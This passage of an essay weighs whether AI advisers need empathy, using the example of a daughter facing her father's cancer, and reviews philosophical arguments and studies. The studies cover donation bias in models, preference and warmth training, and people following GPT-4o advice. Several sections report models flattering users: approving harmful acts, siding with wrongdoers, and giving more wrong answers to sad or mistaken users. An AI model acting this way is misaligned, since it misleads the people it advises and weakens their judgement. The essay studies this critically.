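Studies in which two groups read the same words can't test the claim about the quality of advice, because both groups received equally good advice. Any difference in their ratings must come from something else. Wenger and colleagues compared different words, but they asked the writers for empathy and compassion, not guidance, and didn't check whether anyone made a better decision afterwards.

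If the message to the daughter had ended by telling her to ask her father what he wants from the time he has left, that would have been good advice whether a person or a machine sent it. An adviser's lack of feeling could make the advice worse only by changing what it says, for instance because an adviser who cared would have thought harder about her father. It could also make good advice less useful if she ignored it because it came from a machine.

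## Does good advice need an adviser who can feel?

A doctor who felt nothing for the daughter might still know everything about her father's cancer. Some philosophers think this doctor would give worse advice than a colleague who felt more, because emotion helps people notice what matters. Others think the unfeeling doctor might do better, because emotion also makes people unfair.

### Noticing what matters

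The psychiatrist Jodi Halpern has long argued that feeling improves a doctor's judgement. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, extend her account to machines. They describe clinical empathy as imagining, with one's emotions as a guide, what a particular moment is like for a patient. The doctor *resonates* with the patient, which means that the doctor's emotions respond to the patient's as they change. Their argument has roughly five steps:

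1. A consultation contains more information than an adviser can use, so good advice depends on attending to what matters to this person.
2. People often show what matters through changes in emotion before they say it, if they ever say it.
3. Resonating with those changes leads an adviser to imagine the situation as it is for that person, and so to notice what matters.
4. An AI system cannot resonate. It can only apply generalisations about people to data about this one, and it has no intention to help that could direct its attention.
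5. Therefore an AI system notices what matters only by accident, and vulnerable people should not have to depend on it for care.

Suppose the daughter describes her father's scans in a steady voice but hurries over the evening when he talked of stopping treatment. A doctor who resonates with her feels uneasy then and asks what her father said. She admits that she changed the subject before he could finish. The doctor could ask the question without recalling that relatives of cancer patients often avoid such conversations, or working out how a doctor would feel in the daughter's place.

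Montemayor and colleagues cite studies in which patients first hinted at their feelings, for example by saying anxiously that a headache kept coming back, and told the doctor more only once they sensed a response. In other studies, patients trusted doctors more when the doctors seemed worried, and patients with more trust were more likely to follow treatment. This matters because patients do not follow about half of medical recommendations as given. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised also coped better with the diagnosis.

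These findings concern what patients perceived, so a doctor with a good manner but no emotional resonance might have had the same success. Of the benefits, only fuller disclosure improves the advice itself, since trust and coping help people act on advice they already have. People often disclose more to a machine than to a person. Montemayor and colleagues doubt that patients who know they are talking to AI would benefit in the same way, but they accept that this needs research.

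The claim that a machine could be right only by accident is hard to defend. If a model asked about the father's wishes nearly every time a relative left them out, its success would not be accidental, whatever it intended. Montemayor and colleagues also concede that an empathiser needs no particular conscious feeling, only attention that follows the other person's emotional shifts. Researchers can test whether a model's responses follow those shifts, and Claude's internal representations of a user's emotions suggest that this is at least partly possible. The philosophers reply that even a conscious machine would lack the social and emotional motives that guide such attention, but they give little reason to think that no machine could ever acquire those motives.

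Others make more modest claims. *Why care resists coding* (2026) attributes medical AI's limits to how developers currently build and deploy it, and objects mainly to systems that replace clinicians in dealing with patients. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, a standard that AI can plausibly meet. Halpern's account could still be right about how good doctors come to understand their patients. It would also suggest that current models miss what people don't say directly, as several did when researchers buried a story's important facts.

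Doctors can also miss what patients need. The Hastings Center's *Artificial Empathy* notes that empathy can decline during medical training, and that a doctor who knows how to manage symptoms may struggle to answer when a patient asks whether treatment is worth enduring.

Brain injuries provide a different reason to think that judgement needs feeling. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio described a businessman, Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobe to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* (Nerantzi, 2025) recounts that Elliot became emotionally numb, took irrational risks and got stuck on choices as small as picking a doctor's appointment. Damasio came to think that Elliot could no longer give different options different values. An adviser like Elliot could list the considerations for and against a third round of chemotherapy but be unable to say which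 mattered most.

But Elliot's brain had relied on emotion to make decisions before he lost part of it. A machine that never relied on emotion may weigh options in another way, as a chess program does. So while his case is good evidence that people need feeling to decide well, it is weak evidence that any decision-maker would.

### Knowledge from living with other people

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita argues that an adviser needs moral knowledge that comes only from relationships. High-stakes decisions have a factual side, such as a patient's test results, and a moral side, which concerns how people should treat each other. When a motorway pile-up fills an emergency department, doctors go back and forth between the two, revising their judgements as new patients arrive. DeVita thinks people learn to do this through years of dealing with one another, and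 that a machine cannot have the experiences that teach it.

A nurse might tell a grieving son that his mother's death was a release, see from his face that it was too soon, and from then on wait for families to say it first. A model has been trained on a great deal of writing about grief, but it has never had to stay with someone in person after saying the wrong thing to them.

DeVita considers a way around this problem proposed by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg. Developers would survey people about which features of a case matter morally, remove the effects of bias and train a system on the results. In deciding who gets a kidney, for example, medical compatibility and time on the waiting list matter, but race does not. DeVita replies that people often break their own rules for good reasons, that a shared judgement may be wrong, and that people who agree on the relevant features disagree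 about how to weigh them.

Human advisers face the same problems. Children learn morality from fallible parents, and members of a transplant committee disagree about whether a patient's health should count for more than a long wait. Language models also don't apply a fixed list of rules, so they can learn from text that people make exceptions. DeVita's remaining claim, that it is "hard to imagine" how a machine could acquire relational knowledge, is a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that one couldn't.

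The argument works better as a warning about gaps in a model's training data. Nurses write down only some of what they learn from families, and a model learns mostly from what people write down. Developers could narrow the gap by training models on how families fared after taking advice, but the data would still lack whatever nobody recorded.

### Does morality depend on empathy?

These arguments belong to an older dispute. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that people approve of qualities that benefit strangers because they share the strangers' pleasure. Kauppinen (2016) explains in *Empathy and Moral Judgment* that, on the simplest version of this view, people must empathise with someone before they can make a moral judgement about others.

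The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that people can make moral judgements without empathy. They condemn tax evasion, although it is unclear who suffers from it, and they condemn famines with far too many victims to empathise with. Prinz offers a simpler explanation, that people react to kinds of action. Once they classify an act as stealing, they disapprove without thinking of the victim. A language model can also learn which kinds of action people condemn. But Prinz's theory only partly supports defenders of AI advisers, because he thinks disapproval is itself an emotion. On his view, a model that felt nothing could predict moral judgements without making any.

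In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett (2002) rejects the emotional account more thoroughly. She compares psychopaths with autistic people, since researchers have attributed a lack of empathy to both. Psychopaths often understand what others feel but care little about it. Autistic people often have trouble taking another person's perspective, yet many are conscientious and care about morality. Kennett concludes that autistic people's moral thinking supports Immanuel Kant's account, which bases morality on reason, over Hume's. In her view, psychopaths fail to see that anything beyond their present desires can give them a reason to act.

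If Kennett is right, an adviser without feelings could still advise the daughter well, as long as it responded to reasons such as her father's right to refuse. But Kauppinen points out that many researchers believe autistic people do share others' feelings and mainly have trouble working out what those feelings are. If so, autistic people aren't an example of morality without affective empathy.

The evidence about psychopaths is also mixed. One test measures whether people can tell moral norms from conventions, such as the rule against talking in class. In a 1995 study, criminal psychopaths said that breaking either kind was wrong even if the authorities allowed it. A 2012 study found that offenders with high psychopathy scores were no worse at making the distinction than those with low scores, although the emotional part of the score made a difference. Prinz suggests that psychopaths feel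 too little fear for punishment to teach them morality. *In defense of empathy* (Passos-Ferreira, 2015) replies that people who feel little fear also can't share other people's fear, so a lack of empathy may still be part of the cause.

Passos-Ferreira argues that human beings need empathy to develop into moral agents, but accepts that there could be moral systems without it. Her argument leaves open whether a machine needs empathy, because a machine doesn't develop as a child does. According to Kauppinen, a community may adopt norms because they fit its members' empathy, and individuals can then learn those norms without empathising. A language model could learn norms this way from people who felt empathy, even though it feels none itself.

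Kauppinen expects people who lack empathy to judge badly when the rules they have learned conflict or give no answer, though he knew of no experiment that had tested this. The daughter's question involves conflicting rules. The models that changed their answers with the wording of a dilemma behaved roughly as Kauppinen would predict, though indifference might also explain the changes.

### Partial, and bad with numbers

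Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom think empathy often makes moral judgement worse. Bloom calls it "a spotlight focusing on certain people in the here and now". It favours people who are nearby, attractive or similar to ourselves, and nobody can empathise with more than one or two people at once. Prinz cites an experiment in which people read about a woman waiting for medical treatment. Most chose to move her ahead of anonymous patients who needed it more.

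An adviser to the daughter could make the same kind of mistake. A doctor who shares her father's dread of next week's infusion may give too little weight to the months it could add to his life. Bloom would want the doctor to rely on reasoning and compassion instead.

Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, accept most of these charges but want to discipline empathy rather than abandon it. They take empathising with someone to mean imagining being that person and feeling as they do. People can do this deliberately, so reason can direct it. For example, we worry more about a pain expected this afternoon than about an equally bad one expected next year. If we deliberately imagine next year's pain, we will worry about it more and may do something to prevent it. We can likewise imagine the suffering of one person in a large group and remind ourselves that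 everyone else's is just as real.

Persson and Savulescu also doubt that Bloom's alternative, compassion, would work. It has the same biases as empathy, since people feel more compassion for a single child than for a crowd. And knowing that someone is in pain may not move us to help, since a skilled torturer knows it too. They fear that without empathy we might not care about anyone's welfare, including our own future welfare.

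Kauppinen traces this kind of discipline back to Hume and Adam Smith, who thought people correct their sympathies by taking a more impartial point of view. Hume gives the example of a judge who takes money from a poor man and gives it to a rich one because the law requires it. Sympathy with the poor man would reverse the decision, but Hume thinks we approve of the system of law because we sympathise with everyone it benefits. Kauppinen concludes that empathy is probably irreplaceable in developing good moral judgement, but that relying on it in each case would be unwise.

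A disciplined adviser would imagine the third round of chemotherapy from the father's side as well as the daughter's, and next spring as well as next week. Persson and Savulescu hold that nobody can adequately imagine a pain without having felt something like it, so a model with no sensations could not do this in their sense. It could still describe each person's situation and make sure it left nobody out. But imagining other people's situations also gives people a motive to help, whereas a model's motive, if it has one, has to come from its training.

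### Is a language model like a psychopath?

Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed as a psychopath, wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". Language models also learned about emotions from words, which is one reason people often compare them to psychopaths. Misselhorn made a version of this comparison, and Montemayor and colleagues worry that developers are building "psychopathic" machines that are good at cognitive empathy but incapable of emotional empathy.

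Nerantzi compares an AI agent that selects the best actions for reaching a given goal with the controlled, successful psychopath, who is more likely to be in a boardroom than a prison. She argues that both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and that both are good at finding ways to reach their goals. Both can also imitate feelings they don't have, which makes manipulation easier.

However, psychopaths are conscious people who can feel pleasure and pain, and Nerantzi finds insufficient evidence that any AI system is conscious or can feel. She also notes that AI agents pursue goals that someone else has set. A psychopathic doctor at the private clinic would study the daughter's fears to profit from them. A model has no salary to protect, so whether it exploits her fears depends on what its developer or the clinic has trained or told it to do. This can also happen without anyone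 intending it, as sycophancy does.

Asking why an act is wrong may reveal a lack of concern in people, but it would work badly as a test of models. In one study, researchers asked psychopaths why it is wrong to hit a child. Some answered, "It's not socially acceptable," as if it were a matter of etiquette. A language model would probably mention the child's pain, because it learned to speak by predicting text and that is what most people would write. Its answer is therefore weaker evidence of concern than the same answer from a person.

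Nerantzi's subject is responsibility. Courts hold psychopaths criminally responsible although they lack moral emotions, so that lack alone can't justify exempting AI agents. Anyone who thinks it does should reconsider how the law treats psychopaths. Advice calls for similar consistency. If the daughter learned that her father's excellent oncologist had never felt compassion for anyone, she would have no reason to think his past advice was bad, but she would have reason to wonder what he would do if honest advice went against his interests. She should wonder the same about a model.

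### Do models escape empathy's biases?

If Bloom is right about empathy, an adviser that feels nothing might be fairer than one that feels a lot. Inzlicht and colleagues, including Bloom, saw no favouritism in their informal tests of ChatGPT. A much larger experiment had a different result. It examined the *identifiable victim effect*, the tendency to give more to one named person than to many people known only through statistics.

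Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, tested 16 models from nine companies in ten experiments with 51,955 usable responses. In the basic experiment, Raiyan told the model it had earned $5 and could give some of it to Save the Children for a food crisis in Africa. Some prompts then described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, while others gave statistics about millions of hungry people. The model chose a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5.

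On average, models gave $4.06 after reading about the girl and $3.79 after reading the statistics, a standardised difference of 0.22. Eight of the 16 gave significantly more for the girl and two gave significantly less. The table shows average gifts for six of the 16 models.

| Model | Gift for the girl | Gift for the statistics | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
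| LLaMA 3 70B, trained as an assistant | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA 3 70B, before that training | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

A review of experiments on people found an effect of about 0.10, and Raiyan concludes that the models' overall bias is about twice as large. The human figure is uncertain, because a large replication in 2023 found no effect. The models that gave less for the girl weren't clearly more rational. Raiyan attributes their choices to a preference for helping the greatest number, but the money went to the same cause in both cases, so a consistent giver would have given the same amount.

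Raiyan also argues that training a model to be an assistant strengthens the bias, perhaps because graders like responses that sound caring. The main evidence is LLaMA 3 70B, whose standardised difference rose from 0.47 to 1.38 after this training. But the gap in donations grew only from 86 to 99 cents. The standardised difference rose mostly because the trained model's answers varied less, since it gave the full $5 for the girl every time. This was also the only usable before-and-after comparison, because the smaller LLaMA model often failed to answer in the required format before assistant training. GPT-5.2 also had extensive training but leaned the other way, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training.

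In a separate experiment, asking the models to reason step by step made the bias worse, raising the standardised difference from 0.15 to 0.41. Raiyan suspects that each sympathetic sentence led to another, but did not analyse the reasoning. Asking the models to consider lives saved per dollar eliminated the difference. Nearly all could define the bias when asked, but after a warning that explained it, they gave just as much for the girl and less for the statistical victims. The models also responded poorly to the number of victims, giving an average of $3.29 for one and $2.38 for three million.

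These results are weaker because, in nine of the ten experiments, the prompt told the model that it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer as a person would. A model that followed this instruction might reproduce a human bias that it wouldn't show as an adviser. The basic experiment also included prompts without this instruction, so it is better evidence of how models behave by default.

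Other studies found related biases. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models rated the same person as more moral when told that the person had been wronged. On a nine-point scale, the increase ranged from 0.5 points, about the same as in people, to 1.9. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models divided money among people requesting aid, and the amounts depended on whether circumstances or the applicants' own choices had caused the need. The median gap was $165, and it grew to $280 when the prompt asked who would benefit most. A model that reasons this way might judge the father's treatment differently if his cancer had followed forty years of smoking.

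So an adviser doesn't have to feel anything to favour the person with the more moving story. Models may have learned this bias from charity appeals and news reports, and their functional emotions might contribute, though nobody has tested that. A weaker version of Bloom's hope is still reasonable, because a developer can sometimes remove a bias from a model with a sentence of instructions, which doesn't work on a human adviser. But the instruction has to suit the question. Telling a model to count lives saved per dollar may help it advise a charity, but wouldn't help it advise a daughter who asks what she owes her father.

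### Taking a moral view on trust

Suppose the daughter stops pressing her father only because a model told her to. This is *moral deference*, adopting a moral view on an adviser's word without grasping the reasons for it. Few people would object if she took the oncologist's word about survival rates. Many philosophers think deferring on moral questions is worse, but they disagree about why.

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that people need to understand why an action is right, not just know that it is. If the daughter's brother asks why she has given up on their father, she can't explain. Like the hospital volunteer with the leaflet, she won't know whether the advice still applies if her father becomes delirious. She also deserves less credit for backing off because she was told to than she would for doing it because it is her father's body and his remaining time.

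Defenders of moral deference reply that doing the right thing can matter more than understanding it. If the daughter has slept badly for a week and knows that fear is distorting her judgement, trusting somebody calmer could be responsible, and her father would be just as free to stop treatment. Everyone also starts out deferring, since children follow moral rules long before they can explain them.

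Someone who takes her aunt's or a priest's word on a moral question understands the answer no better than if she takes a model's. But she may have better reasons to trust one adviser than another. She can't easily check moral advice against results, as she could a weather forecast, so she has to judge the source. She has known her aunt all her life, saw how her aunt treated her own dying mother, and knows which subjects make her aunt unreasonable. She knows much less about why a model answers as it does, and it might have given the opposite advice if she had asked a slightly different question. Still, she may know just as little about the hospital chaplain, and people sometimes trust relatives out of loyalty even after years of poor moral advice from them.

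A patient can learn from a leaflet what its writers knew. A model could likewise pass on people's moral knowledge even if, as a critic might argue, it has none of its own because it has no feelings. But no particular writer is responsible for a model's answer, so the model could combine sensible remarks by many people into advice that none of them would have given.

Deferring to a model is also riskier when many people do it, because a popular model could give the same bad advice to thousands of families, whereas the aunt's mistake would hurt only one. If most of those families had stopped working out the reasons for themselves, fewer people could recognise the mistake.

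The daughter can avoid many of these problems by asking for reasons. She can get explanations from a model for as long as she likes, even at midnight, when an aunt may be too tired to give them. The explanations might not describe how the model arrived at its advice, but she can judge the reasons on their merits. If one reason is that her father has twice talked of stopping and nobody has asked him why, she can see for herself that this matters. She no longer has to trust the model on that point, so it makes no difference there whether the model feels anything. This only works if she asks, though, and someone who is frightened and short of sleep may just want to be told what to do.

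## Does training a model to sound caring make its advice worse?

Developers train models partly on which answers people like, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model could learn sycophancy along with warmth. If the daughter writes that a third round of chemotherapy is sure to cure her father, the comforting answer will be false, and training may have favoured it.

### How training can reward agreement

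In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta measured how strongly people's choices between answers favour agreement. In one large dataset, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, with annotators from five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. But on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost when users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships.

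Even a slight preference can have a large effect on training. Once a judge has scored a model's answers to a prompt, one common method makes each answer more or less likely according to this formula:

push towards an answer = (its score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose three answers score 7.0 and a more flattering one scores 7.2. The push towards the flattering answer is about 1.7. It would be the same if that answer had scored 10, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

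When the judge is a model, its instructions can introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained separately on each of 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% when trained on their opposites. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

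However, preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. On a test of how readily models validate users and accept their framing, the models scored 41% to 53% after learning to predict text and 75% to 84% after training on example answers. Preference training then changed the scores by at most four points. If larger commercial models develop in the same way, the examples that developers choose matter at least as much as what raters like.

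### Five models trained to be warm

Warmth training is further training that makes a model's replies sound friendlier and more caring. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, applied it to five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. To make the training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people. They told GPT-4o to use reassurance and caring language and to validate the user's feelings, but to keep every factual detail, so that the models would learn only a warmer tone. These instructions appear in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

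The researchers then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, including 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia.

The gap depended on whether the user also mentioned a feeling or suggested a wrong answer, as in some versions of the questions.

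| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong answer the user believed | 11.0 |
| A wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, but that range is well above the average and covers only the worse combinations of model and message. The pattern is still bad for someone like the daughter, because people who ask for advice about a sick parent are often sad and often have a mistaken hope.

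Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the gap. For the most informative comparison, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a direct, concise and neutral style and trained three of the models on them to sound cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to increase errors, but by less and not consistently.

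### Was warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, think that training on the conversations themselves caused much of the drop in accuracy. They trained three small models on a larger set of conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. The original replies often lowered accuracy as much as the warm ones. On questions about common misconceptions, the Llama model lost 9 points either way. A DeepSeek model lost 27 points in mathematics with the original replies and 23 with the warm ones. Retraining a model on long chats may make it worse at short factual questions, whatever their tone.

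This is a serious objection, because Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a version on the unaltered replies. But their cold models learned from the same conversations and did not get much worse, which is hard to explain if the conversations were the problem. Model size may explain why the results differ, since Shi and colleagues used only small models, which may forget more easily. They also used about ten times as many conversations. The cold rewrites may also have improved the models by making their answers more direct, which would have hidden some damage.

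When Shi and colleagues switched to training examples that resembled the test questions, most of the losses disappeared, even with warm replies. The exception was a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states when not under pressure. Warm training lowered honesty on this test by 9 to 23 points in all three models. Training that matched the tone to the task, with firm replies to mistaken users and warm ones to distressed users, did better on honesty in every case. So even the critics' results suggest that a model can lose honesty if it is trained to be warm in every situation.

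A model can sound warmer without becoming more compliant. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained with a less agreeable persona became safer and sounded warmer. This fits the tone-matching result, though neither experiment included the largest commercial models.

### Approving of what users have done

Questions with right answers are only a small part of personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models approved of users' past or planned actions. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also approved of 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's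 signature.

The approval often sounded like neutral analysis. In one example from Stanford (2026), a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined a conflict in which Reddit users had judged their side to be wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving model. Afterwards they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on seven-point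 scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, named source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person. About 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Yet people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In all three experiments, approval made people more likely to say they would return to the adviser, by 13% in the first and third. A company that trains its models on such ratings would have a reason to keep the flattery.

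A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Both depended on whether the reply approved of their conduct, so a flattering model that sounded like a machine would have done about as much harm. Approving replies were also less likely to consider the other person's point of view, which in the daughter's case is her father's.

### Compared with what?

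These experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval, which may have made people more apologetic than they otherwise would have been. In the live chats, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some of those who felt less need to apologise may have been right.

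In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after chatting with an ordinary model, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting with it than they did when deciding alone. The more sycophantic model reduced this effect but did not push people further apart than deciding alone did.

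A biased adviser can therefore still be useful, because it may mention facts and objections that the person hadn't considered. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected AI advice to drive people apart. But the decisions studied were mostly economic, with little pride at stake. Someone deciding whether to apologise to a sister may be less open to the other side of the argument.

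The two studies also seem to disagree about whether people like flattery. Participants in the economic study found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results could be right if people prefer approval to criticism but tire of too much approval. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time, so the market may not reward increasing sycophancy.

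### Would a friend be more honest?

Cheng and colleagues compared AI with strangers on the internet, who could be blunt without consequences. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to this in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng as saying that "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" in ordinary social life, and that a less sycophantic model might also seem less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that strangers are a reasonable standard because many users expect a neutral outside opinion from AI. They accept that nobody has yet tested whether closer advisers would be more or less approving.

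Friends may give worse advice than strangers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people tell white lies and soften difficult truths to protect their relationships, and they suspect that models learned the link between warmth and evasion from human writing. The daughter's aunt might also assure her that she is doing the right thing, to avoid an argument at a terrible time. The second experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that the aunt's approval would be no safer than an AI's, because an approving reply affected people's judgement about equally whether they thought it came from a person or from AI.

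The aunt has some advantages in correcting the daughter's view. She has probably heard the father's side, while a model usually has only the daughter's account. If the aunt is too soft, a brother or a nurse may still challenge the daughter. Remembering the user could make a model more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

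### Reducing flattery without turning cold

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations that Anthropic studied, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Pushback from users seems to be part of the cause. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which users pushed back and in 9% of the others, and users pushed back most often about relationships. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

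Anthropic wrote practice scenarios about relationships based on the ways that people push back, and trained newer models on them. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Anthropic acknowledges that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training contributed. It also used its own models for the grading.

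An independent test of newer models found that they were still often sycophantic. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user put pressure on eight models over five replies. They scored sycophancy separately from coldness, defined as ignoring, distorting or overriding what the user had shared. With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to test for it. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them. When building the test, the researchers favoured scenarios that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

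They tried two other sets of instructions, one that put accuracy first and one that asked for firmness about the facts and warmth in proportion to the situation. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that two of the models failed.

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4 | 0.9 | 64.4 | 5.5 |
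| Firm and warm | 8.2 | 0.9 or less | 24.9 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy first | 3.1 | 15.5 | 7.4 | 41.8 |

Asking the models only for accuracy nearly eliminated sycophancy but often made them dismissive. Asking for both accuracy and warmth removed more than half of the sycophancy without making them colder. The researchers had tuned these instructions on their own test, so the instructions might work less well elsewhere.

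Results also depend on what a test counts as sycophancy. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), one test ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models and another ranked it the least. The first mainly measured whether models gave in to users on facts, and the second whether they protected the user's self-image. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that the second test can also count ordinary sympathy as a failure. Training a model to do well on that test might make it colder without making it more honest.

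### Missing empathy or the wrong target?

The experiments on warmth training suggest that the quality of a model's advice depends more on what the model learns to aim for than on whether it feels anything. The original, warm and cold versions of a model presumably didn't differ in how much they felt, yet the warm version made the most mistakes. Claude also became less sycophantic after training that graded its answers against a written standard instead of users' approval, although Anthropic can't show that this was the reason. Developers could also change preference training itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a version that keeps the model as close as possible to the usual result without increasing how much it agrees with users.

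A defender of human advisers could reply that concern keeps a kind adviser honest. A nurse who cares how the daughter will feel in six months has a reason to correct her now, even if a manager asks the nurse to be gentler. If a model gets more facts wrong when its tone changes, it seems to have no such reason, or only a weak one. This is fair evidence that current models lack stable concern for their users. But concern does not guarantee honesty, since people who love each other also tell white lies. The firm and warm instructions also made models more honest, although no one had first established that the models cared.

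The daughter also needs more than accuracy. A cold model might give her the correct survival figures and ignore her fear. If patients say more once they sense a response, as Montemayor and colleagues report, she might end the conversation before mentioning that her father wants to stop. The model's advice would then be factually correct but leave out what her father wants.

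## Do people follow AI advice, and does it help them?

Accurate, honest advice won't help the daughter if she ignores it, and it may not help even if she follows it. Most of the experiments described so far ended once people had read or rated a reply, but a few researchers have checked later what people did and how they were doing.

### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a trial that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 people, a sample broadly representative of UK adults. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about their own situation. The trial then randomly assigned about eight in nine of them to discuss a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The rest, a control group, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

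Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. In the control group, which had received suggestions about hobbies from GPT-4o, 59.5% said they had followed them. Nobody checked what participants had actually done. Because the control group's figure was also high, much of the 75.6% probably reflects how readily people try a chatbot's suggestions on any subject, or say that they did.

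People followed high-stakes suggestions about as often as trivial ones. To measure the stakes, the researchers had a model grade how consequential, time-consuming and hard to undo the main suggestion in each conversation was. Participants with very severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them still said they had. People followed advice slightly more often when GPT-4o had received personal details about them (77.7%, compared with 73.6%), and also when the advice had surprised them. Most of the problems were fairly ordinary, though, so it is hard to tell from this trial what somebody in the daughter's position would do.

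### No happier three weeks later

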